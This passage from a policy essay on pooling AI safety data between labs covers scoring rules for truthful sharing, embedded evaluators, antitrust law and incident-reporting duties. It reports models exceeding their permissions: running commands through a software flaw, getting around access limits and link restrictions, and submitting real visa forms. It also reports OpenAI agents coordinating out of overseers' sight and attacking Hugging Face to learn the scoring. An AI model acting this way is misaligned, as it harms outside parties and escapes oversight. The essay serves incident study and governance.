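If outsiders could see which labs had run the test, unraveling would work again, but labs would have less reason to test. A lab that tested would have to publish its score, which would average 50. Customers would also assume a score of 50 for a lab known not to have tested, so the testing lab would pay for the test and, on average, gain no reputation. A pool could solve this by requiring its members to run an agreed set of tests. Members then couldn't skip those tests or hide the results, although they could still hide incidents.

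### Comparing each lab's data with the others'

Statisticians have worked on detecting invented data by comparing what different contributors submit. Later methods build on *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023), in which participants each pay to collect measurements of the same unknown average. Each participant wants to minimize the squared error of its estimate plus its spending on measurements.

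Suppose four labs measure a quantity with a standard deviation of 10, and each measurement costs 1 in the same units as the squared error. A lab working alone takes 10 measurements, for a squared error of 100/10 = 10 and a cost of 10, or 20 in total. If all four take 5 and pool them, each has a squared error of 100/20 = 5 and a cost of 5, or 10 in total. But if the other three supply 15 measurements, the fourth does best by taking none, which brings its total to 100/15, or about 6.7.

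Requiring five measurements from every lab doesn't solve this. A lab could make up five numbers, receive the others' data and ignore its own. If the pool checked for implausible numbers, the lab could take one or two real measurements and generate the rest around them.

Chen and colleagues deal with both problems without using money:

1. The pool splits the other labs' data into two parts and gives the first part to the lab unchanged.
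2. It compares the lab's submission with that first part.
3. It adds random noise to the second part before handing it over, and adds more noise the more the submission differs.

If a lab collects too little data or makes data up, its submission may look different from the others', and it then receives worse data in return. Chen and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which every lab collects a reasonable amount of data and submits it truthfully. No lab does worse than it would alone, and the labs' combined errors and costs are at most twice the lowest possible total. Slightly weaker results hold for data that don't follow a normal distribution.

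For safety data, this punishment has the same drawback as excluding a lab from the pool, since it could lead the lab to release a less safe model. It is also unclear how anyone would add noise to a written account of an incident.

Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, give each contributor a score that can determine a payment. Suppose the data are the numbers of attempts that attackers needed to get past a safeguard. Lab A's score works as follows:

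1. The pool picks one number at random from the other labs' data, say 40.
2. It calculates what fraction of the others' remaining numbers are 40 or less, say 70%.
3. It predicts that fraction from A's submission alone, say 60%.
4. A's loss is the square of the difference, here 0.1² = 0.01.

In the exact version, the pool makes the best possible prediction from A's data, so if A changes the data, the prediction can only get worse. Clinton and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that submitting more genuine data always lowers the expected loss. The method therefore discourages both withholding and inventing data, at least when sharing is free.

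The best prediction requires knowing in advance how likely different patterns of data are. Without this knowledge, a comparison can reward invented data. Suppose an attack succeeds in 60% of attempts, and a lab estimates that rate from four attempts. If the lab adds two invented successes and two invented failures, its estimate moves halfway towards 50%, and the average squared gap between the estimate and the true rate falls by about 70%. A simple comparison would reward the invented results, but the exact version already allows for the small sample, so the lab gains nothing from them. In simulations with similar yes-or-no data, three standard statistical comparisons each rewarded at least one of two kinds of faking, while the exact version penalized both.

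Nobody knows in advance how likely different kinds of AI failure are, so a pool would probably need the simpler version, which predicts directly from A's data, supplemented if necessary with some of the others'. Clinton and colleagues prove that in this version lying can't lower a lab's expected loss by more than ¼(1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* is the number of items used to make the prediction and *b* is the number it is compared with. This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because an honest lab's expected loss never exceeds that amount and a loss can't be negative, so no lie could gain more.

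The experiments are better evidence for the simpler version. In one, a contributor with 500 real sentences from a set of questions about articles added 500 written by a small language model, and its average loss rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. With 2,500 real sentences and 2,500 generated ones, the loss rose from 0.00003 to 0.0005. With 1,000 real photographs of flowers and 1,000 generated ones, it rose from 0.0002 to 0.0032. The standard comparisons also caught these fakes. But the generators were small models of about a billion parameters. An AI developer has far stronger models and could imitate the records it had already received from the pool.

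### What the comparison would cost

In the applications that Clinton and colleagues describe, either a buyer funds the payments or contributors receive data instead of money. The labs could also fund the payments themselves, so that the payments sum to zero. With six labs, the pool could compare A's data only with B's and C's, and divide A's charge among D, E and F. Those three could not influence the charge, so they could not gain by making A look dishonest.

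The sums become very large when records are expensive to share. Suppose each of the six labs holds 13 records and each record costs $5 million to share. Under the simpler version without topping up, the thirteenth record lowers a lab's expected loss by only 1/936, so the charge per unit of loss would have to be about $4.7 billion to make sharing it worthwhile. On average, an honest lab would then pay about $91 million and receive the same amount from the other labs' charges, but in any one year the difference could be large. The method is more practical for cheap and plentiful data, such as logs of attempted jailbreaks.

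### Related data and independent costs

Comparisons like these rely on the labs' data coming from a common source. The 1979 formula requires independent types, so the two requirements conflict if a lab's type includes its data. A lab whose logs are full of one kind of attack should expect its rivals' logs to contain that kind too.

Both requirements can hold if only the costs of sharing are private in the sense that matters to the formula. Suppose A's cost depends on its own contracts and lawyers and reveals nothing about B's cost, while both labs' records come from the same attackers trying every model they can find. The pool could then run two sets of payments:

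1. The labs report their costs. The 1979 formula determines who contributes and what everyone pays.
2. The contributors hand over their data. The comparison determines a charge for each, and the pool refunds the average amount that an honest lab would pay.

An honest contributor expects to break even on the comparison, so the comparison doesn't change what it should report about its cost. The charges must be high enough that even a lab with the highest possible cost would rather hand over everything than break its promise. The value of the data to other labs must also depend on something the pool can observe, such as the number of records.

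The arrangement fails if the costs of sharing depend on what the records contain, and they probably do. A lab that has found a serious fault has a high cost of sharing and a reason to suspect that its rivals have found the same fault, so its own cost is evidence about theirs. It is more plausible that costs don't depend on content for attack logs, because one more successful jailbreak barely changes a lab's legal exposure.

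### Incidents that don't resemble the others

A comparison can penalize a lab for being unusual as well as for lying. Suppose A runs many agents on live websites, so half of its ten records involve such agents, compared with 10% of the other labs' records. If the pool compares these proportions, the squared difference is 0.4² = 0.16. If A withholds four of its five agent records, its proportion drops to one in six and the squared difference to about 0.004. A payment intended to discourage false data would reward A for hiding the kind of records that the other labs have fewer of.

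The proofs exclude this case by assuming that everyone's data come from the same distribution. That assumption is plausible for attacks by outsiders, who often try several developers' models, but not for the false murder tip, which followed from one company's instructions to one model.

An alternative is to judge each record on its own merits. *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction that ranks sellers by their reported cost, divided by the quality of their data and its estimated contribution to a model's performance. The paper proves that reporting costs honestly is a dominant strategy. The quality score covers how clean, diverse, novel and well labeled the data are, and the paper assumes it can be verified. But an invented incident report could score well on all four, so the auction does not solve the problem of checking.

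### Inspectors inside the companies

An inspector with access to a lab's logs can compare a record with the events it describes. Inspection also makes it possible to use payments to deter labs from omitting records. If hiding a record saves a lab $5 million and an inspector has a 10% chance of finding it, a penalty of more than $50 million makes hiding unprofitable. With a 50% chance, a little over $10 million is enough.

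Two developers began admitting such inspectors in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's reports.

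Earlier terms were much tighter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to stop publication but didn't use it, and it redacted nothing. With the wider access, METR could examine extensive private data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

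Redaction seriously limits what others can learn from an independent assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers", the same companies that would receive the contents of a pool. However, METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and a statement that a lab had pooled everything it held would be a conclusion of that kind.

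METR can also say that a redaction took place and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers then know that the company had something to disclose, as unraveling requires. They still can't assume the worst, because a company may also have commercial reasons to redact harmless material.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on November 16 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms that Transluce describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are narrower than METR's at Anthropic, and Transluce says they do not give it "employee-level" access. For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine a handful of models, including their raw chains of thought, along with selected internal evaluations and many transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests and can ask for redactions. Transluce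 can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a condition on what the team can report. The team can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, but it can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

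NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An inspector might first learn from such messages about an incident that was never formally recorded. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

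None of the four could certify that OpenAI had pooled all its safety data. An assessor who sees selected evaluations can check that those are accurate, but can't rule out that others exist. METR's planned work at OpenAI comes closest. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says METR will look for misbehavior in its largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR might therefore be able to say how complete OpenAI's records are for that run.

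METR's access at Anthropic is broad enough to make a general certificate conceivable, but some people doubt its verdict would be worth much. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to employees of AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges wrote this a month before the new access began, but six people are still a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. Funding is also a problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. A pool's inspectors should probably not get their income from the lab they inspect, since their certificates would determine who pays penalties.

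### Failures that the developer has not found

An inspector who can see everything a developer knows may still miss incidents that the developer hasn't noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. The company says these are the cases it has "identified to date".

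According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic took more than two months to detect the false murder tip and notify the police, which it did on October 7. If a pool had asked Anthropic in August for all its incident records, Anthropic's answer would probably have been honest but left out the tip.

Another incident stayed hidden for longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found the three cases of unauthorized access that it disclosed in July. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. Staff found them in August while gathering material for an outside inspection by METR.

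Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious. If inspectors had instead read a random million of the 481 million, they would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing any of the four. Inspectors therefore have to rely on automated searches, and if they use the developer's own model, it may overlook the same mistakes in the transcripts that it made when it acted.

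Developers don't have all the evidence about their own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute ran on Claude Mythos 5. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. The institute, not Anthropic, observed the behavior and first reported it. Business customers who run agents on their own systems may have similar evidence that no developer has seen.

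An inspector could more realistically certify a search than a complete record. The inspector would certify which logs the lab had searched, how and when, and that the lab had pooled everything it found. The pool could then pay for the search directly. In the earlier example, it could pay A slightly more than $1 million for a verified search and slightly more than $5 million for any record the search produced, instead of $7 million for a record alone. The average payment would be about the same, but A would gain less by inventing an incident.

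## Running the payments: shared beliefs, collusion and competition law

Inspectors can check a lab's records, but the 1979 formula also requires numbers that no records contain. To calculate a lab's expected externality, an organizer has to know how likely each type is among the other labs, and the labs have to accept its figures. The theorem assumes this shared forecast, an organizer that can enforce the payments, and a legal system that allows them.

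### Who would supply the probabilities

In the two-lab example, each lab's net gain from pooling, in millions of dollars, is 9, 3 or −6 with equal probability. Suppose the organizer wrongly believes that B's gain is −6 with probability 60%, and 9 or 3 with probability 20% each. A's expected externality then changes as follows.

| A's report | Payment to A with the correct forecast | Payment to A with the wrong forecast |
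|---|---|---|
| +9 | 2 | −1.2 |
| +3 | 4 | 2.4 |
| −6 | 3 | 1.8 |

The budget still balances, because B funds whatever A receives. But if A is at +9, it now does better by lying. Its gain from pooling plus its payment averages 7.8 (9 − 1.2) if it is honest and 8.4 (6 + 2.4) if it claims +3. The labs then fail to pool when A is at +9 and B is at −6, although pooling would give them a combined gain of 3.

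The organizer has some room for error. A stays honest if the organizer puts B's chance of being at −6 anywhere between about 17% and 50% and splits the rest equally between the other two types. As with correlated types, this tolerance depends on there being only three types.

With this mistake, A loses an average of 1.8 per decision and B gains about 1.5, because B pays A less and avoids some pools that would have hurt it. Each lab therefore has a reason to persuade the organizer that it is usually reluctant to share. Past reports are also an unreliable guide, since a lab could claim −6 this year to look reluctant next year. The organizer could instead forecast B's type from the other labs' past reports, which B can't influence. That works only if the labs are similar, and half a dozen companies would take years to produce a useful sample.

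### When honesty is not the only equilibrium

Bayesian incentive compatibility leaves room for other equilibria, in which the labs lie because they expect one another to lie. The two-lab example with the correct payments has no such equilibrium:

1. A lab that gains from pooling never claims −6, because claiming +3 earns it a higher payment and never leads to less pooling. Only −6 labs report −6, so at most a third of reports are −6.
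2. A +3 lab would claim +9 only if its partner reported −6 more than two thirds of the time. It is therefore honest.
3. At least a third of reports are then +3. A −6 lab would claim +3 only if fewer than a sixth were, so it is honest too.
4. Exactly a third of reports are therefore −6, which is enough to keep a +9 lab honest.

The bets that can keep labs honest when their types are correlated also create a bad equilibrium. In the three-lab version, each pair of labs bets on matching the third lab's report, and a lab loses money if its own report differs from the third lab's while its opponent's matches. Suppose B and C always report −6. A can't bring about pooling by itself, because 9 − 6 − 6 is negative, and it would lose both its bets if it reported anything other than −6. If the stakes are high enough, A also reports −6, and the labs never pool their data.

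d’Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, in *Unique Implementation in Auctions and in Public Goods Problems*, remove such equilibria by letting each participant propose an extra bet along with its report. The bet must lose its proposer money on average if the others are honest. A could propose to receive 1 if B reports −6 and to pay 2 otherwise. If B is honest and their types match 60% of the time, A loses at least 0.2 on average. If B always reports −6, A wins every time and would want to raise the stakes without limit, so the bad equilibrium falls apart. The other labs fund A's bet in equal shares, which keeps the budget balanced. When everyone is honest, nobody proposes a bet.

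This method makes honesty the only equilibrium if the labs' beliefs meet a further condition. Each type of lab assigns a probability to each combination of the other labs' types, and no two of these probabilities may be equal, even across the different types a lab might have. If two are equal, a lie can go undetected. For example, if +9 and +3 labs are equally common, they could swap reports, and the reports would look just as they do when everyone is honest. Nearly all beliefs meet the condition, and d'Aspremont and colleagues conclude that with three or more participants, a balanced scheme with a single equilibrium almost always exists for any decision rule. But their argument assumes that bets can be any size, and somebody has to guarantee that the losers will pay.

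### Deals between some of the labs

If all the labs coordinate their reports, they can't gain as a group by lying, because their payments sum to zero and honest reports already lead to the decision with the highest total payoff. But if only some of the labs coordinate, they can gain at the expense of the rest.

Suppose three labs, A, B and C, use the 1979 payments, with the same three equally likely types, and pool if their reports add up to more than zero. Each lab is paid its expected externality, which is about 5.33 if it reports +9, 6 if it reports +3 and 4.67 if it reports −6. A's true value is +9 and B's is −6, and they tell each other so. If both report honestly, the pool goes ahead when C reports +9 or +3. If both report +3 instead, the pool goes ahead in the same cases, but the total paid to A and B rises from 10 to 12. C funds half of the increase, so A and B together gain 1, which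 they can split privately, and C loses 1.

A and B first have to learn each other's types, and each has a reason to mislead the other when they divide the gain. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort study such collusion in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000), where the participants who make side deals have related private information. Keeping safety data reports secret until the deadline would not prevent these deals, because A and B can talk beforehand. An organizer could watch for labs that report +3 suspiciously often, but with so few decisions a year, the organizer might take a long time to notice a pattern.

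### Risk, small labs and enforcement

The theorem assumes that labs care only about their average payoff. A lab that dislikes risk may accept a lower average payoff for a steadier one, so honesty isn't guaranteed. In the two-lab example, though, honesty is also the safer choice. An honest +9 lab gets 7, 8 or 9, while a +9 lab that claims +3 gets 1, 9 or 11, with a lower average.

Equal shares are a bigger problem for small labs. Suppose A's data are worth 40 to C, a large company, and 2 to B, a start-up. The 1979 formula would pay A 42 and charge B half of that, so B would pay 21 for data worth 2 to it. The proofs of honesty and balance work for any fixed division of the bill, so the contract could charge B 2 and C 40 instead. It would have to set the division in advance, using estimates that don't depend on what B and C report.

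Deposits can secure the payments as well as keep labs from leaving. In the two-lab example, no lab ever owes more than 2, so a deposit large enough to stop a lab from leaving after it has seen the reports would also cover any payment it owes.

Someone also has to hold the deposits, keep the reports secret and decide when a lab has broken the rules. d'Aspremont and colleagues describe the designer's position in such theories as "somewhat inside somewhat outside the game". An industry body would be in a similar position, because it would have to penalize the companies that fund it. An independent trustee would be more credible, working under a binding contract that courts or arbitrators could enforce. But courts generally won't enforce a contract that breaks competition law.

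### The data and the payments carry different legal risks

The Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between rivals, bans those "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts typically condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue.

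Exchanging information attracts scrutiny because rivals who know one another's plans can compete less hard without agreeing to. Records of past failures pose a fairly small risk of this. Felstead thinks sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration under the rule of reason. The risk rises if a record reveals prices, release dates or plans for unreleased models, but the pool could often remove those details without losing the safety lesson.

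The payments are harder to defend because the 1979 formula requires labs to report what sharing would cost them and what they would gain, which can include profits and expected sales. Labs exchange much less information if they report to a trustee and never see one another's figures, and the formula needs secret reports anyway.

The formula also raises a competition concern because it aims to maximize the labs' total payoff, as a cartel would. A court might object in particular to withholding data from a lab because its safer product would take customers from the others. The contract could leave lost customers out of the calculation, but the labs would still care about losing them, so honest reporting might no longer be their best choice.

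Denying outsiders access reduces free-riding, but it could look like a boycott. A small developer that couldn't afford the fees would have a plausible complaint, especially if the members included all its largest competitors.

European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that meet several conditions, including giving consumers a fair share of the benefits. According to a 2023 EU regulation on joint research, which Felstead quotes, cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the parties contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". That reasoning supports pooling more strongly when the labs hold different records than when they all hold the same ones. It offers less support for payments based on the labs' joint profits. The EU's competition chief has argued that rivalry between AI companies itself reduces risk, according to Law360's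 *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### How developers could comply now

The Frontier Model Forum says its "legal and technical infrastructure" protects intellectual property and ensures that its members' exchanges comply with antitrust law, but it gives few public details. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes the Forum's director telling Congress that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, in which a company trains a model on a rival's outputs. They had not discussed how to counter it, the director said. The existing exchange shows that the law leaves some room, but members' caution limits what they share.

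Felstead surveys several ways to give AI safety collaboration more protection under antitrust law. Congress could widen the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees the rule of reason for joint research contracts and lets participants limit any damages to actual rather than triple losses. It could also copy the exemption that a 2015 law gives companies for sharing information about cybersecurity threats. Federal agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbor for safety research. The guidelines of 2000 presumed that some collaborations were lawful, for example if the participants held no more than 20% of the market, but a safe harbor with that limit would be of little use to the leading AI labs.

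The research act suits a payment scheme better than it suits most AI safety work. Just Security argues that AI researchers generally can't use the act's notification process, because urgent collaboration often has no formal contract, but a payment scheme needs a contract anyway. The act excludes exchanges of cost and profit information unless the venture reasonably requires them, and labs could argue that the payment formula can't work without this information.

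They could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states how it would respond to a proposed plan. Reviews often take months, which is too slow for a warning about a live attack, but a pool that settles its payments once a year could wait.

### The 2026 bill and the argument over an exemption

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, with a companion bill in the House, that would exempt some AI safety collaboration from antitrust law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information or assistance about six kinds of risk, including weapons, threats to critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to address those risks. They would also need internal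 controls on using what they received for other purposes.

The bill would protect much of the data but probably not the payments. OpenAI's improvised message board might count as a loss of control, while the false murder tip fits none of the six categories well. "Assistance" includes "other resources", which might cover money. But the exemption does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or "exchanges of price or cost information", and it makes no exception for price or cost information that a venture needs. A pool could therefore have its records protected and still be sued over its cost reports, prices or treatment of outsiders.

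Supporters of an exemption argue that the greatest harm comes from collaborations that never happen. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones already on the market. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may limit joint work on unreleased models. Just Security, whose contributors helped develop the proposal, adds that official guidance can't stop private or state lawsuits. In 2014 the agencies said antitrust law did not prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, but Congress passed an exemption the following year anyway.

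Opponents doubt the companies' motives. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking in a personal capacity, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek both exemptions and new regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse". Most antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

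Much of this opposition concerns a request by Anthropic's chief executive for permission to coordinate a slower pace of development, which would restrict output. The Chamber put its question to the experts in those terms. Sharing records of failures would not restrict output, so the case for exempting it is stronger. But payments that depend on the labs' joint profits would bring the pool closer to what the critics fear.

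An exemption for the data also seems easier to obtain than one for the payments. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill. The agencies are rewriting the guidelines they withdrew in 2024, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Until the law is clearer, developers could share records without payments, or have an outside body set fixed fees so that no developer has to report its costs. Fixed fees would be easier to defend, though less precise than the 1979 payments.

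## Other ways to get safety data shared: equal exchange, subsidies and legal duties

Labs could avoid the legal problems of payments by swapping records one for one. A government or charity could instead pay for the records, or a law could require labs to share them. The table compares these options with the payments in the 1979 mechanism.

| Arrangement | Does it bring in all the data? | Who pays? | What must someone check? | Who can refuse? |
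|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 payments | Only when that gives the labs the highest total gain | The labs pay one another | That records are genuine and complete | Any lab that hasn't signed a binding contract |
| One-for-one swaps | Only if the labs hold equal amounts | Nobody | That records are genuine and of similar value | Any lab, but it then receives nothing |
| Outside subsidy | Yes, if it is large enough | Taxpayers or donors | That records are genuine and complete | Any lab |
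| Legal duty | Only what the law covers and the labs find and report | Each lab bears its own costs | That labs leave nothing out | No lab within the law's reach |

### Swapping records one for one

*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* studies a simple rule for sharing without money. Each pair of participants swaps as many items as the smaller holder has.

Suppose lab A holds ten records, B four and C one, with no overlap. Under equal exchange, A and B swap four records each, and C swaps its single record with both of them. A ends up with all 15 records, B with nine and C with three. Full sharing would take 30 transfers, because each of the 15 records would go to two labs, but equal exchange produces only 12. At least five of A's records reach nobody, and C, which has the least experience of failures, gains only two records, fewer than either of the others.

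The rule holds back this much to make participants collect data in the first place. Suppose three labs can each run safety tests. The first result a lab sees is worth 11 to it, the second 10, the third 9 and so on, and each test costs 6.5.

- A lab on its own runs five tests, since the fifth result is worth 7 and the sixth only 6.
- If the labs share everything freely, they run five tests between them, because nobody will pay 6.5 for a sixth.
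- If they swap one for one, each lab can run three. When all three labs run a third test, each pays 6.5 and receives three more results, worth 5 + 4 + 3 = 12.

Each lab then sees nine results, which also maximizes the three labs' total gain. They could get stuck at two tests each, because a lab that ran a third alone would have nobody to swap the result with. Every lab therefore reports what tests cost it and what results are worth to it, and the mechanism recommends the largest amounts that the labs would all be willing to collect.

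Labs do best by answering truthfully if the organizer can enforce the recommendation. The organizer can do this by giving nothing to a lab that submits less than recommended and no extra credit to one that submits more. This result holds whatever the other labs' costs are, so the organizer doesn't need a forecast of their types, whereas the 1979 formula requires one. Without enforcement, a lab can pretend to be reluctant so that the others collect more, then collect more than it promised and swap it for their extra data.

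The paper assumes that data are expensive to collect and free to copy. Incident records are more often cheap to collect and expensive to share, but swapping can help there too. In the example of the three developers, each record is worth $4 million to each of the others and costs its owner $5 million to share. Under one-for-one swaps, a developer that kept its record would receive nothing, so all three would share and gain $3 million each.

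A single sensitive record can undo this. If A's record would cost $12 million to share, A would keep it and drop out. B and C would then each get only one record, worth $4 million, at a cost of $5 million, so they would stop sharing too. A could solve the problem by paying B and C $2 million each for their records. A would gain $4 million, and B and C would gain $1 million each.

Swapping also gives developers an incentive to split one failure into several records or to offer their least revealing records. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that every item comes from the same source and is worth about the same. Logs of attempted jailbreaks fit that assumption much better than accounts of a new kind of failure do.

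### Paying with outside money

A sponsor could pay reluctant labs enough to make them willing to join, at an average cost of about $4 million per decision in the two-lab example. The subsidy could also reflect benefits to the public, which balanced payments among the labs leave out.

The drawback of a subsidy is that the sponsor also pays for records that labs would have shared anyway. Suppose each record is worth 8 to the other labs and 10 to the public, and costs its holder anything from 0 to 12 to share, with every cost equally likely. If the other labs pay 8 per record, holders will share two thirds of the records. An added subsidy of 4 brings in the rest, but the sponsor pays it on every record, so it spends 4 per record for an average of only 3.3 in extra public benefit.

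A sponsor that weighed only its own spending against the public's benefit would do best with a subsidy of 1, which raises the proportion of records shared from 67% to 75%. Sharing every record would still be best for the labs and the public together, because each record is worth 18 and costs at most 12. But a finance ministry might not want to pay some of the world's most valuable companies more than their costs. A large reward for warnings could also speed up the race between labs, as in Ding's model.

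The closest published proposal to a payment scheme is a deposit. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that developers pay money before joining a reporting framework and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. This needs no outside money and gives members a reason to stay and cooperate. But a developer only gets its own money back, so the deposit doesn't compensate it for what it loses by sharing. A developer that expects to lose by reporting would refuse to pay the deposit unless a law required it.

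The same proposal recommends safe harbors, which protect companies from some legal consequences of what they report. A safe harbor can encourage sharing as a subsidy does, without spending public money. In the two-lab example, balanced payments would be just enough to make all three types join if the most reluctant type lost 1 from pooling rather than 6. If legal risk accounts for the other 5, a safe harbor that removed that risk could replace the sponsor.

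A person harmed by a model could still lose evidence for a lawsuit. They would lose less if the protection covered only the copy in the pool and left courts free to demand the developer's original logs.

### What the law requires in late 2026

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires developers to report that a model has broken out of its controls. The table lists the main duties elsewhere and a White House demand that isn't based on a reporting law.

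| Source of the duty | What developers must report | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | Take effect at the start of 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | In force |
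| The White House task force | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Officials are designing the process |

The state laws define a critical safety incident so narrowly that, in Fischer and Presta's view, no breakout so far has clearly qualified. California designed its law partly to produce evidence for later policy. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an approach in which companies choose their own safety practices and the government checks what they say about them. It lists getting enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

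In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form found the live version on a State Department site and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The president's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for developers to report to federal officials.

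The day after that meeting, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. It covers a much wider range of events than the state laws do. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

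The false murder tip fits poorly into the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, but it would probably count under the three agencies' practices, since the agencies give unauthorized communication with outsiders as an example. The agencies exclude behavior that an attacker caused with a malicious prompt, but such behavior is a large part of what the Forum's members already share, so the two channels complement each other. According to Hoefer, developers may report near misses as well as incidents to the agencies, but they don't have to.

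### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

Legal duties have produced little of the sharing so far, as the most serious known incident shows. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

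GovAI notes that Californian officials said this didn't reach the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, though it isn't clear that it had to. Fischer and Presta explain that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. In non-binding guidance, the European Commission says that the term includes cybersecurity breaches. The AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation.

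The attack would clearly count as a control incident under the federal practices, which the agencies published three months later. But most of what other developers know about it comes from a technical report that OpenAI chose to publish and an investigation it chose to allow.

GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents from companies, their victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. It recommends that the rules:

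- cover near misses, and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigation of the most serious cases;
- specify which data developers must preserve, and make it easier to trace an agent to its operator;
- test safe harbors for early and candid reports;
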